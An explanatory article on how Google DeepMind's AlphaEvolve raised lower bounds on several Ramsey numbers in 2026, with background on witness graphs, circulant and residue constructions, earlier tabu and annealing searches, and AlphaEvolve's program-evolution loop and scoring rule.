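# AlphaEvolve's 2026 lower bounds for Ramsey numbers

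## Ramsey numbers and the five bounds reported in March 2026

In March 2026 three researchers reported that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a large language model writes and rewrites computer programs, had raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of points that guarantees a network will contain either a group of a given size in which every two points are linked, or a group of a second given size in which no two are. For all but the smallest group sizes, nobody knows the exact number, only a lower and an upper bound.

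*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) raised the lower bound for R(3,13) from 60 to 61, for R(3,18) from 99 to 100, for R(4,13) from 138 to 139, for R(4,14) from 147 to 148 and for R(4,15) from 158 to 159. The first version of the paper reported these five bounds. The version of 21 April 2026 added R(4,16), R(4,18), R(4,19) and R(4,20), for a total of nine. Ansh Nagda was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind, Prabhakar Raghavan at Google, and Abhradeep Thakurta at Google DeepMind.

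### The definition

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every pair, and an independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. For two whole numbers r and s, the Ramsey number R(r,s) is the smallest n such that every graph on n vertices contains a clique of size r or an independent set of size s.

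The usual illustration is a party where the guests are vertices and an edge joins any two guests who know each other. R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees three mutual acquaintances or thirteen mutual strangers, whoever knows whom. Frank Ramsey proved in a 1930 paper that such a number exists for every pair of group sizes.

Many papers state the same definition in terms of colours. They take the complete graph on n vertices, written K_n, in which an edge joins every pair, and colour each edge red or blue. If red means "joined" and blue means "not joined", a clique of size r becomes a red K_r and an independent set of size s becomes a blue K_s. Cremer (2026), in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, defines R(r,s) as the smallest n for which every red-blue colouring of K_n contains a red K_r or a blue K_s. Swapping the two colours shows that R(r,s) = R(s,r), so tables need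 only list pairs in which r is no larger than s.

### Why R(3,3) is 6

In the smallest interesting case, R(3,3) is at most 6, because every graph on six vertices contains a clique or an independent set of size 3. To prove this, let v be any vertex of such a graph. Of the five other vertices, v either has edges to at least three or lacks edges to at least three, because two of each would make only four. Suppose v has edges to a, b and c. If an edge joins any two of these, say a and b, then v, a and b form a clique of size 3. If no edge joins any two of them, then a, b and c form an independent set of size 3. If v instead lacks edges to three vertices, the same argument works with edges and missing edges exchanged.

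Five vertices are too few to force a clique or an independent set of size 3. The 5-cycle, which places the numbers 0 to 4 round a circle and joins each to its two neighbours, contains neither. A clique of size 3 would need three vertices that are all next to one another, which is impossible on a circle of five. An independent set of size 3 would need three vertices with no two adjacent, which takes a circle of at least six. So R(3,3) is more than 5, and the only value left is 6.

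The first half of this argument was set as a competition problem in Hungary in 1947 and in the American Putnam competition in 1953, according to *Small Ramsey Numbers* (Radziszowski, 1994). Radziszowski has kept this survey up to date for over thirty years, and specialists use it to look up the current records. Its eighteenth revision, dated 24 April 2026, is 149 pages long.

### One graph is enough for a lower bound

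A witness graph for R(r,s) is a graph on n vertices with no clique of size r and no independent set of size s. The 5-cycle is the simplest example. A single witness graph proves that R(r,s) is at least n+1. It rules out n directly, and it rules out every smaller number because deleting vertices from it cannot create a clique of size r or an independent set of size s.

The proof is valid as long as the graph passes a check, whether the graph came from a lucky guess, algebra, or a program written by a language model.

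Finding such a graph is hard because adding an edge can break up independent sets but can also complete a triangle, and removing an edge has the reverse effect. To show that R(3,13) is at least 61, one needs a graph on 60 vertices, which means deciding whether to put an edge between each of 1,770 pairs. To avoid a clique of size 3, each of the 34,220 triples of vertices must lack at least one edge. To avoid an independent set of size 13, each of the roughly 5.2 trillion sets of 13 vertices must contain at least one edge.

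### Circulant graphs

Researchers often narrow the search to highly symmetric graphs, most commonly circulant graphs. The vertices of a circulant graph are the numbers 0 to n−1, arranged in a circle, and the distance between two vertices is the number of steps between them the shorter way round. An edge joins two vertices exactly when their distance belongs to a chosen set, called the distance set. For example, the 5-cycle is the circulant graph on five vertices with distance set {1}.

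A slightly larger example gives the lower bound for the next Ramsey number, R(3,4). It has eight vertices and the distance set {1, 4}, so each vertex is joined to its two neighbours and to the vertex directly opposite. The graph has no triangle, because two steps along edges from any vertex lead either back to the start or to a vertex at distance 2 or 3, and no edge spans those distances. An independent set of size 4 would have to consist of every second vertex round the circle, but that set contains opposite vertices, which are joined by an edge. The graph is therefore a witness for R(3,4) ≥ 9, and 9 is the exact value. On seventeen vertices, the distance set {1, 2, 4, 8} gives a witness for R(4,4) ≥ 18, which is also the exact value.

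The restriction makes the search much smaller. A circulant graph on 60 vertices involves 30 yes-or-no choices, one for each possible distance, compared with 1,770 for an unrestricted graph. Candidates are also easier to test. Rotating the circle by one step maps the graph onto itself, so any clique or independent set can be rotated to include vertex 0, and a test only needs to check those that do. Circulant graphs also take little space to write down. *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) specifies a witness on 251 vertices, which has 31,375 pairs, by listing 32 distances.

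The largest witness for a given pair need not be circulant. Every vertex in a circulant graph has the same number of edges, but the graphs Cremer used to raise the lower bounds for R(6,8) and R(8,10) in October 2026 have vertices with differing numbers of edges.

### Why upper bounds are a different kind of problem

An upper bound is a claim about every graph of a given size. To prove that R(3,13) is at most 61, one would have to show that no graph on 61 vertices is a witness. Such a graph has 1,830 pairs of vertices, so there are 2^1830 ways to place the edges. That number has 551 digits, and no computer can check that many graphs one at a time. A long search that finds no witness isn't a proof, since it may have missed one. As Nagda and colleagues point out, an example cannot prove an upper bound, and their method applies only to lower bounds.

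What can settle it is an argument that covers all graphs at once, such as the one above for six vertices. That argument generalises. Take a graph on R(r−1,s) + R(r,s−1) vertices and pick a vertex v. Either v has edges to at least R(r−1,s) of the others, or it lacks edges to at least R(r,s−1) of them. In the first case, the vertices joined to v contain an independent set of size s, or else a clique of size r−1, which v enlarges to size r. The second case is the mirror image. Hence

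R(r,s) ≤ R(r−1,s) + R(r,s−1),

and one can take a further 1 off the right-hand side when both numbers there are even.

R(2,s) is s, because a graph with no edges is one big independent set. Starting from these values, the rule gives upper bounds of 6 for R(3,3), 9 for R(3,4), 14 for R(3,5) and 18 for R(4,4), all of which are exact. Its next bounds are too high. It gives 19 for R(3,6), which is actually 18, and 31 for R(4,5), which is actually 25. Radziszowski remarks that many of the better upper bounds needed massive computations.

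For R(3,s), much of that work consists of counting edges. If a graph has no triangle, the vertices joined to any one vertex form an independent set. So no vertex in a witness for R(3,13) can have more than 12 edges, which limits a witness on n vertices to 6n edges. But a graph also needs many edges to keep its independent sets small. Proving that it needs more than 6n shows that no witness on n vertices exists. Refinements of this idea produced the current upper bounds of 68 for R(3,13) and 120 for R(3,18).

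### How little is settled

The exact value of R(r,s) is known for nine pairs, excluding the trivial cases where r is 1 or 2. Greenwood and Gleason determined R(3,4), R(3,5) and R(4,4) in 1955. The most recent is R(4,5), which Brendan McKay and Radziszowski determined in 1995 with heavy use of computers. The last column below gives the number of different witness graphs of the largest possible size, counting two graphs as the same if renumbering the vertices turns one into the other.

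| Pair (r,s) | R(r,s) | Largest witness graphs |
|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | 6 | 1 |
| (3,4) | 9 | 3 |
| (3,5) | 14 | 1 |
| (3,6) | 18 | 7 |
| (3,7) | 23 | 191 |
| (3,8) | 28 | 477,142 |
| (3,9) | 36 | 1 |
| (4,4) | 18 | 1 |
| (4,5) | 25 | 352,366 |

The number of largest witnesses follows no visible pattern. R(3,8) has nearly half a million, while R(3,9) has one. Nobody can tell in advance whether a search for an unsolved pair has many targets or few.

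Computers have since rechecked most of these values. Kejriwal (2026), in *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean*, proved the values for (3,3), (3,4), (3,5), (3,6) and (4,4) directly from the definition in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step. Kejriwal's proof of R(3,7) = 23 still assumes two long parts of the classical proof. Other groups had already produced machine-checked proofs for (3,8), (3,9) and (4,5).

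The ranges are narrow just past the edge of the table. R(3,10) is either 40 or 41, and R(5,5) lies between 43 and 46. *A Computer-Assisted Proof that R(5,10;5,8)=21 for the Generalized Threshold Ramsey Number* (2026) still gave this range for R(5,5) in October 2026. Strong evidence suggests that R(5,5) is 43. Researchers know 656 witnesses on 42 vertices and conjecture that there are no others, but no one has proved this. The ranges widen quickly further out, and R(6,6) could be anything from 102 to 160.

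### The five bounds

The pairs whose bounds AlphaEvolve improved lie well inside the range where the exact Ramsey numbers are unknown. The earlier records came from M. Kolodyazhny, Geoffrey Exoo, Milos Tatarevic, and Exoo and Tatarevic working together, who all found their graphs by computer. These records were between 6 and 20 years old when the new bounds appeared.

| Ramsey number | Old lower bound | New lower bound | Vertices in the new witness | Old record | Best upper bound |
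|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 60 | 61 | 60 | Kolodyazhny, 2015 | 68 |
| R(3,18) | 99 | 100 | 99 | Exoo, 2006 | 120 |
| R(4,13) | 138 | 139 | 138 | Exoo and Tatarevic, 2015 | 256 |
| R(4,14) | 147 | 148 | 147 | Exoo and Tatarevic, 2015 | 307 |
| R(4,15) | 158 | 159 | 158 | Tatarevic, 2020 | 364 |

Each new witness graph has one more vertex than the previous record, which rules out one possible value of the Ramsey number. This leaves eight candidates for R(3,13), down from nine, and 206 for R(4,15), down from 207. The upper bounds in the last three rows come from computations by Vigleik Angeltveit and McKay between 2019 and 2024. Radziszowski describes this work as unpublished and also lists weaker upper bounds of 291, 349 and 417 for the same three numbers.

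The survey's April revision credits Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta with all five bounds. Two of its tables list R(4,15), but only one has the new bound of 159, while the other still has 158. The revision came out three days after the version of the paper with nine bounds, but it still gives the older records for the four added pairs.

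## How lower bounds were found before AlphaEvolve

### Why blind search fails

A graph on 60 vertices has 1,770 pairs of vertices, each either joined by an edge or not, so there are 2^1770 possible graphs, about 6.7 × 10^532. Many of these are the same graph with its vertices renumbered, but 60 vertices can be numbered in only about 8 × 10^81 ways, so more than 10^450 different graphs remain.

Generating graphs at random does no better. A witness for R(3,13) on 60 vertices has at most 360 edges, about a fifth of the pairs. If a program includes each edge with probability 1/5, the average graph contains about 270 triangles and 140,000 independent sets of size 13, while a witness contains neither. Raising the probability reduces the number of independent sets but adds triangles, and the average total never falls much below 780.

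Practical searches at this size therefore cut the choice down, start from a graph that is already close to a witness, or do both.

### Circulant graphs and the test at vertex 0

Thirty yes-or-no choices define a circulant graph on 60 vertices, so there are 2^30 possible distance sets, about 1.07 billion, which a computer can check one by one.

Each test also takes little computation, because it only has to cover cliques and independent sets that include vertex 0. The other three vertices in such a clique of size 4 are neighbours of 0 and form a triangle, so the graph has a clique of size 4 exactly when the neighbours of 0 contain a triangle. By the same reasoning, it has an independent set of size s exactly when the vertices with no edge to 0 contain an independent set of size s−1. In a circulant graph on 127 vertices where every vertex has 42 neighbours, the clique test covers 11,480 triples.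 Without the symmetry, it would have to cover 10.3 million sets of four vertices.

Checking a circulant graph for triangles is simple enough to do by hand. One example is the circulant graph on 35 vertices with distance set {1, 7, 11, 16}, which *Some New Ramsey Colorings* (Exoo, 1998) credits to J. G. Kalbfleisch's 1966 doctoral thesis. The distance between two neighbours of 0 is the sum or difference of two members of the set, measured the shorter way round. The possible values are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 17, which is every distance from 1 to 17 except the four in the set. The graph therefore has no triangle, and adding any edge would create one. It also has no independent set of size 9, so R(3,9) is at least 36, which is its exact value. *New Computational Upper Bounds for Ramsey Numbers R(3, k)* (Goedgebeur and Radziszowski, 2012) proves that this is the only witness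 on 35 vertices, so in this case restricting the search to circulant graphs excludes no witnesses.

The number of distance sets doubles with every two vertices added, reaching 2^50 at 100 vertices. In a 2003 paper, Heiko Harborth and S. Krause used branch and bound to find the best lower bounds that circulant graphs can give up to 102 vertices. A branch-and-bound program decides on the distances one at a time, and as soon as its decisions force a violation, it skips every distance set that extends them. According to Radziszowski, their results imply that no circulant graph on fewer than 102 vertices can improve any bound in the main table of his survey, except possibly those for R(3,k) with k at least 13. This doesn't cover any of the five numbers that AlphaEvolve improved in March 2026, because R(3,13) and R(3,18) are among the possible exceptions and the other three need graphs with more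 than 102 vertices.

Because a circulant graph is symmetric under rotation, rotating one forbidden clique produces others, so the graph has either no violations or a whole batch of them. Calkin, Erdős and Tovey used this in *New Ramsey Bounds from Cyclic Graphs of Prime Order* to argue for searching graphs with a prime number of vertices. When the number of vertices n is prime, every clique has n different rotated copies, whereas when n is composite, some cliques land on themselves after part of a turn and have fewer. If violations are equally common on average but come in larger batches, more graphs have none.

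This heuristic doesn't guarantee a witness, and the same paper shows that random circulant graphs contain too many violations on average for the argument to become a proof. Search results were mixed but encouraging. For R(6,6), every prime up to 101 had a circulant witness, except possibly 97, while the largest composite number known to have one was 74. For R(4,5), however, there is a circulant witness on 24 vertices but none on 23, which is prime. Calkin and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had stopped too soon, after a complete search found nothing on n or n+1 vertices. Calkin's group instead went straight to the next prime and raised four bounds with a plain Pascal program on ordinary workstations. Their bound of 80 for R(5,7) took 25 minutes of computing and still stood in April 2026.

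### Residue graphs and the 127-vertex example

The distance set can also come from number theory, without a search. A residue graph has a prime number p of vertices, and an edge joins two vertices when their difference is a perfect power modulo p, meaning that it has the same remainder as some square, cube or higher power when divided by p.

Several record lower bounds come from Paley graphs, the version in which the distances are the nonzero squares modulo the number of vertices. The squares modulo 5 are 1 and 4, which gives the 5-cycle. The squares modulo 17 give the distance set {1, 2, 4, 8}, which proves R(4,4) ≥ 18. The Paley graph on 101 vertices gives R(6,6) ≥ 102, a bound that Kalbfleisch published in 1965 and nobody has beaten.

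For numbers of the form R(4,s), the important residue graph is the one built on cubes modulo 127. Its construction goes as follows.

1. The number 127 is prime, and 126 is divisible by 3. This matters because otherwise every number would be a cube and the graph would have all possible edges.
2. Modulo 127, three different numbers have the cube 1: they are 1, 19 and 107. (For instance, 19³ = 6,859 = 54 × 127 + 1.) So x, 19x and 107x always have the same cube, and the 126 non-zero numbers produce only 126 / 3 = 42 cubes.
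3. Join i and j when j − i is one of these 42 cubes. Every vertex then has 42 neighbours.
4. An edge has no direction, so the rule must give the same answer for i − j as for j − i. It does, because −1 is the cube of −1, and the negative of a cube is therefore a cube. With squares this can go wrong: −1 is a square only when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.

The 42 cubes come in pairs d and −d, so they give 21 distances: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 19, 20, 25, 27, 32, 33, 38, 40, 47, 50, 51, 54, 61 and 63.

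This graph has more symmetry than an ordinary circulant graph. Multiplying every vertex by a cube also maps the graph onto itself, since the product of two cubes is a cube. If the graph had a clique of size 4, one could rotate the clique so that it contained 0, then multiply it by a cube so that it also contained 1. The other two vertices would be common neighbours of 0 and 1, of which there are eleven: 2, 5, 20, 33, 51, 64, 77, 95, 108, 123 and 126. Checking the differences of all 55 pairs against the list of distances shows that no two of these vertices differ by a cube, so the graph has no clique of size 4.

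A computer is needed to show that the graph has no independent set of size 12. Since it also has no clique of size 4, R(4,12) ≥ 128, a bound that Su Wenlong, Luo Haipeng and Li Qiao published in 1998. Earlier searches had given much lower bounds. Calkin and colleagues had reached 98 with a circulant graph on 97 vertices, and Piwakowski had reached 106 in *Applying Tabu Search to Determine New Ramsey Graphs* (1996). The bound of 128 is still the record.

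However, residue graphs exist only for certain primes, and researchers can't choose the sizes of a residue graph's largest clique and largest independent set. To get from the 127-vertex graph to a record for R(4,13), they have to change the graph.

### Adding one vertex

The smallest change is to add a single vertex. Suppose G is a witness for R(r,s), and a new vertex v receives edges to a set N of the old vertices. Since G has no violations, any violation in the enlarged graph includes v. A clique of size r through v consists of v and a clique of size r−1 inside N. An independent set of size s through v consists of v and an independent set of size s−1 lying wholly outside N. The enlarged graph is therefore a witness exactly when both of these hold:

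- N contains no clique of size r−1.
- N contains at least one vertex of every independent set of size s−1 in G.

When r is 3, the first condition requires N to be an independent set, meaning that no two of its vertices share an edge. Extending a 59-vertex witness for R(3,13) to 60 vertices therefore requires an independent set that meets every independent set of size 12. A larger N meets more of these sets but is more likely to contain an edge.

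The 5-cycle shows how an extension can fail. Its independent sets of size 2 are {0,2}, {1,3}, {2,4}, {0,3} and {1,4}. Each vertex belongs to two of these five sets, so N must contain at least three vertices to meet them all. But any three vertices of a 5-cycle include two neighbours. No choice of N works, as expected, since R(3,3) is 6.

For larger cases, we can conclude much less from a failure. Deleting a vertex from a 60-vertex witness leaves a 59-vertex witness, so every 60-vertex witness extends a smaller one, but that smaller one may be a graph nobody has found. If a known witness has no valid N, the practical course is to add the vertex anyway, accept a few violations, and then change edges throughout the graph to remove them.

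### Simulated annealing and tabu search

This repair is a form of local search. The program gives each graph a score, in the simplest case its number of violations, and tries to reduce it to zero one change at a time. In an unrestricted graph, each change adds or removes one edge. In a circulant graph, each change adds or removes one distance, which affects n edges, or n/2 if the distance is half the circle.

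A search that accepts only changes that lower the score soon reaches a graph that still has violations but that no single change improves. Simulated annealing escapes such graphs by accepting some changes that raise the score. In the standard version, the program accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 2 it accepts a change that adds one violation about 61% of the time, at T = 0.5 about 14%, and at T = 0.1 about once in 22,000 tries. A run starts at a high temperature, where the program accepts almost any change, and cools until it accepts only improvements.

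At every step, tabu search makes the best change available, even if that change raises the score. Undoing a bad change is usually the best next move, so the program would often go straight back. To prevent this, it keeps a list of recent graphs and does not return to any of them. Piwakowski used tabu search to raise seven lower bounds, including R(3,13) ≥ 59, R(4,13) ≥ 118 and R(4,14) ≥ 129.

Exoo combined the two methods in 1998. His program calculates how each possible single change would affect the score, rules out those that lead back to any earlier graph, and picks at random from the T best that remain. T is a whole number that starts at about a tenth of the number of possible changes and drops by one every two or three steps. At T = 1 the program always takes the best permitted change, as in tabu search. If it then stops making progress, it resets T to its starting value. Most of the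 computation is counting cliques, but the program can avoid counting all of them because changing the edge between a and b affects only the cliques and independent sets that contain both a and b. A fast routine for counting those therefore matters more than one for the whole graph.

### How Exoo and Tatarevic searched

Seventeen years later Exoo, then at Indiana State University, and Milos Tatarevic set out to see what a fixed amount of effort could achieve across a range of Ramsey numbers. *New Lower Bounds for 28 Classical Ramsey Numbers* (2015) describes their procedure, which starts with strong symmetry and removes it in stages.

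For a given pair and a given n, the researchers first looked for a circulant witness. If they found one, they could increase n and try again. If they found none and n was composite, they looked for a block-circulant graph. Its vertices are split into m circles of d vertices each, with n = m × d, and the graph only has to stay the same when all the circles turn by one step together. On 60 vertices, a circulant graph involves 30 choices, while a block-circulant graph with four circles of 15 involves 118, or 76 if the connections between circles must also be symmetric. If this second search failed too, but either search had produced a graph with few enough violations, which they judged by experience, they dropped the symmetry and changed single edges. On 60 vertices, they could then change any of the 1,770 pairs.

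Their score was not a plain count. In a search for R(4,13), it is easier to remove independent sets of size 13 than cliques of size 4, so a plain count tends to lead to graphs with many small cliques and few or no large independent sets. Exoo and Tatarevic therefore gave the smaller violations a larger weight. Their rule of thumb for R(s,t), with s smaller than t, was to start with a weight ratio between t/s and (t/s)². For R(4,13) a clique would count between 3.25 and about 10.6 times as much as an independent set. The weights then changed as the search ran, according to the rule

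new w = (K·w + f) / ((K + 1)·F),

where w is the weight of one kind of violation, f is the current number of that kind, F is the total number of both kinds, and K is a constant. A kind of violation that persists gains weight, and a graph that was a dead end under the old weights may cease to be one. If K is too small, the weights swing wildly. If it is too large, they change too slowly to free the search. Values from 10 to 100 worked.

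The search used two methods. The main one, tabu search, considered every possible change, excluded those leading to any of the last L graphs, and made the remaining change with the best score. L was 1,000 for graphs of 150 to 200 vertices. The alternative was simulated annealing restricted to edges and non-edges involved in a violation, which the program kept in a regularly refreshed list. This method did not suit circulant graphs, but it did well on several block-circulant ones and was a good alternative when changing single edges.

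For R(4,13), R(4,14), R(4,15) and R(4,16), they started from a known graph, the 127-vertex cubic residue graph. They laid copies of it side by side as blocks and deleted vertices until the result had the size they wanted. The original graph has no clique of size 4 and no independent set of size 12, so they reasoned that it should have room to grow once independent sets of size 12 are allowed. The record lower bound for R(4,13) was then 133, only five more than the record for R(4,12), which suggested that it was weak. They expected to improve the bound for R(4,13) and were surprised when improvements for the other three followed quickly. AlphaEvolve's search for R(4,13) later started from the same graph.

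The starting graphs had few violations, but repairing them was slow. Exoo and Tatarevic thought all four bounds could be raised, though probably only with years of processor time. They had 288 processor cores, which could do a month of single-core work in under three hours, and tried to divide the computing time about equally among the problems. The records therefore reflected where they stopped searching, and there was no particular reason to think they were close to the true values.

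Two other cases from the paper show how unpredictable repair can be. For R(5,10), the search produced a circulant graph on 149 vertices with 149 cliques of size 5 and no independent set of size 10. Because 149 is prime, these cliques are all rotated copies of a single violation. Local search, then deleting one troublesome vertex and searching again, turned the graph into a witness on 148 vertices. For R(4,8), a 60-vertex block-circulant graph with 105 violations led to a witness on 58 vertices after two vertices were removed. Many other block-circulant graphs had fewer than 100 violations, some fewer than 50, but none of them could be repaired. The graph with the fewest violations is therefore not always the best starting point, even though the violation count is the natural guide for local search.

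The paper is also good evidence that circulant graphs are useful. Ten of its 18 new bounds on two-colour Ramsey numbers started from a circulant graph that the search had found, and six more started from a residue graph on 101 or 127 vertices, which is also circulant. Exoo and Tatarevic tried Cayley graphs, which generalise circulant graphs by replacing rotation with the operations of some other group, but circulant graphs gave witnesses on more vertices in every problem they considered.

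### The records AlphaEvolve replaced

The table traces the five numbers from March 2026 up to the records that AlphaEvolve beat.

| Ramsey number | Successive lower bounds | What accompanied the last record |
|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 58 (1966), 59 (1996), 60 (2015) | An article in Russian |
| R(3,18) | 98 (1994), 99 (2006) | The graph, posted online |
| R(4,13) | 118 (1996), 133 (by 2014), 138 (2015) | An article describing the search |
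| R(4,14) | 129 (1996), 141 (by 2014), 147 (2015) | An article describing the search |
| R(4,15) | 134 (1996), 153 (by 2014), 155 (2015), 158 (2020) | The graph, posted online |

The lower bound for R(3,13) rose by two in half a century. Kalbfleisch's bound of 58 stood for thirty years, until Piwakowski raised it to 59 and showed that a published claim of 60 was wrong. M. Kolodyazhny published a correct proof of 60 in 2015, in a journal from Tyumen in Siberia. In 2015 and 2016 he also raised the bounds for R(3,12) from 52 to 53, R(3,14) from 66 to 67 and R(3,15) from 73 to 74. A gain of one is normal for numbers of this kind, but Radziszowski calls these four improvements somewhat surprising because the old bounds had stood for so long.

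The lower bounds for R(4,s) rose in larger steps. Exoo and Tatarevic raised the bound for R(4,13) by five, R(4,14) by six and R(4,15) by two. Working alone, Tatarevic then raised the bound for R(4,15) by another three and brought R(4,16) to 170 by 2020. He posted the graphs online, and the survey cites them as a personal communication, as it does Exoo's 2006 graph for R(3,18).

The previous records for the four numbers added in April 2026 also came from a mixture of sources. Tatarevic held the record for R(4,16), and the bound of 234 for R(4,20) was another personal communication from Exoo. The other two records came from general constructions and needed no separate search. The inequality R(k,l) ≥ R(k,l−1) + 2k − 3, with the known bound of 200 for R(4,17), gives the record R(4,18) ≥ 205. The bound of 213 for R(4,19) came from combining two smaller witnesses that share a common part. Nobody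 had published a better graph for either number, so these two were easier targets than R(3,13). Radziszowski says that some bounds in the higher part of his tables, which includes R(3,18) and all four numbers added in April, should not be that hard to improve.

When only the graph is public, readers can confirm the bound but can't rerun the search or tell how long it took or how many other attempts failed. Nagda and colleagues had this problem when they compared AlphaEvolve's search programs with earlier methods. They limited the comparison to records with a public reference and a computational method, and could not compare their search for R(4,15) with the one that produced Tatarevic's lower bound of 158.

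## How AlphaEvolve evolved and scored search programs

Exoo and Tatarevic wrote their own search programs and tuned them by experience. AlphaEvolve automates much of that work. It keeps a population of programs, uses a large language model to write altered versions of them, and scores each new version with an automatic evaluator. As in natural selection, the programs that score well become the basis for later versions.

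AlphaEvolve searches for better search programs, and each program searches for witness graphs, often by simulated annealing or tabu search.

### Why search over programs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a problem similar to the Ramsey one, which is to find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. Local search would start from a random graph and add or remove edges one at a time. The alternative is to start from a short program that outputs a graph, have the language model write variations on it, and score each variation by the graph it outputs.

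A call to a language model takes far more computation than changing an edge, so the outer loop may test thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates, but it is biased towards graphs with short descriptions. These include the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which is the best graph for the 50-vertex problem, and the 127-vertex cubic residue graph. One line of code decides which of the residue graph's 8,001 pairs of vertices are joined, yet a search that changes single edges has almost no chance of reaching this graph from a random start. Many of the graphs on which local search gets stuck may have no short program, so a search over programs would rarely find them.

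Some of the best graphs have no tidy description. For these, Georgiev and colleagues use what they call search mode, in which each evolved program is itself a search. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, 100 seconds in their example, and scores it by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates. New programs can also start from the best object found so far, so the outer loop favours programs that improve already good solutions. The final result often comes from several programs run in succession, with early ones making rough gains and later ones fine-tuning. Georgiev and colleagues concede that such a chain is hard to interpret, but anyone can still study the final object.

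### One turn of the outer loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, give the cycle as six lines of code. In words, they are:

1. Take a parent program from the database, with some others to serve as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, usually with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. Have the language model propose a change to the parent.
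4. Apply the change, which gives a child program.
5. Run the child and score it.
6. Store the child in the database with its results.

The proposed change normally consists of a passage of existing code and its replacement, so the model can alter one routine in a long program without rewriting the rest. Users can have the model rewrite short programs in full. They also mark which parts of the code it may change.

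Nothing in this cycle retrains the language model. Its later suggestions can improve because the later prompts contain better programs.

The database has to supply good programs while keeping the population varied. If it returned only the best program every time, the population would soon consist of near-copies. According to the white paper, the database draws on two older methods from evolutionary computing. MAP-Elites sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each type, while island models develop several populations separately. A mediocre program with an unusual approach can therefore stay in the database long enough to be used in a later prompt.

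In May 2025, AlphaEvolve combined two language models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many suggestions quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. Georgiev and colleagues later tested how much the choice of model matters. On a fairly easy problem in analysis, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its price per unit of text was 15 to 30 times lower, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also included a weak one. The researchers attribute this to the weak model's ideas being more varied, though poorer on average.

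### From FunSearch to the Ramsey paper

AlphaEvolve's direct ancestor is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. FunSearch already evolved programs with a language model, and it found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for large sets of points with no three in a line in a grid that wraps round. The white paper compares the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
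| Code it evolves | One function of 10 to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Language model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, feedback and other context |

Longer programs matter for Ramsey numbers. Twenty lines are enough to build a residue graph, but a tabu search that keeps a running list of violations and has a fast routine for counting independent sets needs more.

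Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Its most widely known result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported on 67 problems, where AlphaEvolve again mostly matched the best known results and improved on some. They think experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of these improvements, but they stress that one system can work through many problems without an expert setting up a separate search for each.

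The three Ramsey researchers had used AlphaEvolve for an earlier paper on hardness of approximation, announced in September 2025. A typical theorem in that field states that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution within a certain factor of the best one, unless P equals NP. Many of the proofs use a gadget, a small finite structure that translates one problem into another, and a better gadget gives a stronger theorem. Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for gadgets, and the one it found for the travelling salesman problem with distances that obey the triangle inequality raised the factor in the theorem from 117/116 to 111/110.

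Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, contrast this approach with asking a language model for an entire proof, which people often have to repair. Gadgets and witness graphs are both finite objects that a program can check.

In the gadget work, though, checking was slow because the time it took grew exponentially with the size of the gadget. The researchers therefore had AlphaEvolve speed up the checker as well, and it became about 10,000 times faster. An evolved checker could be fast because it was wrong, so they tested each one on examples and had a second language model judge the code. They found that neither test was strict enough alone, but human inspection supported using both together. They also ran the original brute-force check on the final gadgets.

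That paper also reports that AlphaEvolve failed to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. None with 668 rows was known, although a computer can check a candidate in a moment. AlphaEvolve also failed to reproduce a matrix with 428 rows whose construction has been public since 2005. A fast and exact check therefore isn't enough to make a problem suitable for AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues report that it does best when a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise.

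### Algorithm 1

Ramsey numbers fit that description badly, because a graph with even one violation is not a witness and proves nothing. The simplest evaluator would check the graph and return its number of vertices, as the white paper suggests for finding the largest graph with some property. Suppose two programs both find a 137-vertex witness for R(4,13), and one also finds a 138-vertex graph that would set a new record if not for a single forbidden clique. The simple evaluator would give both programs the same score.

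The Ramsey paper deals with this by having each program return two graphs. Its Algorithm 1 works as follows.

1. The first program returns an empty graph.
2. The language model writes a new program on the basis of earlier ones.
3. The new program runs and returns a graph G1, which should be a witness, and a larger "prospect" graph G2, which may still contain violations.
4. If G1 has any violation, the score is −1.
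5. If G1 is valid, the score is its number of vertices. The evaluator doubles this if G1 ties the record and quadruples it if G1 beats the record.
6. G2 adds a bonus of at most one half. The size of the bonus depends on how the number of violations in G2 compares with the number in a random graph.
7. The program joins the population with its score, and the cycle starts again.

For R(4,13), the old lower bound of 138 came from a witness on 137 vertices. The scores before the bonus are therefore:

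| G1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Any graph with a violation | −1 |
| Valid, 100 vertices | 100 |
| Valid, 136 vertices | 136 |
| Valid, 137 vertices (ties the record) | 274 |
| Valid, 138 vertices (beats the record) | 552 |
| Valid, 139 vertices | 556 |

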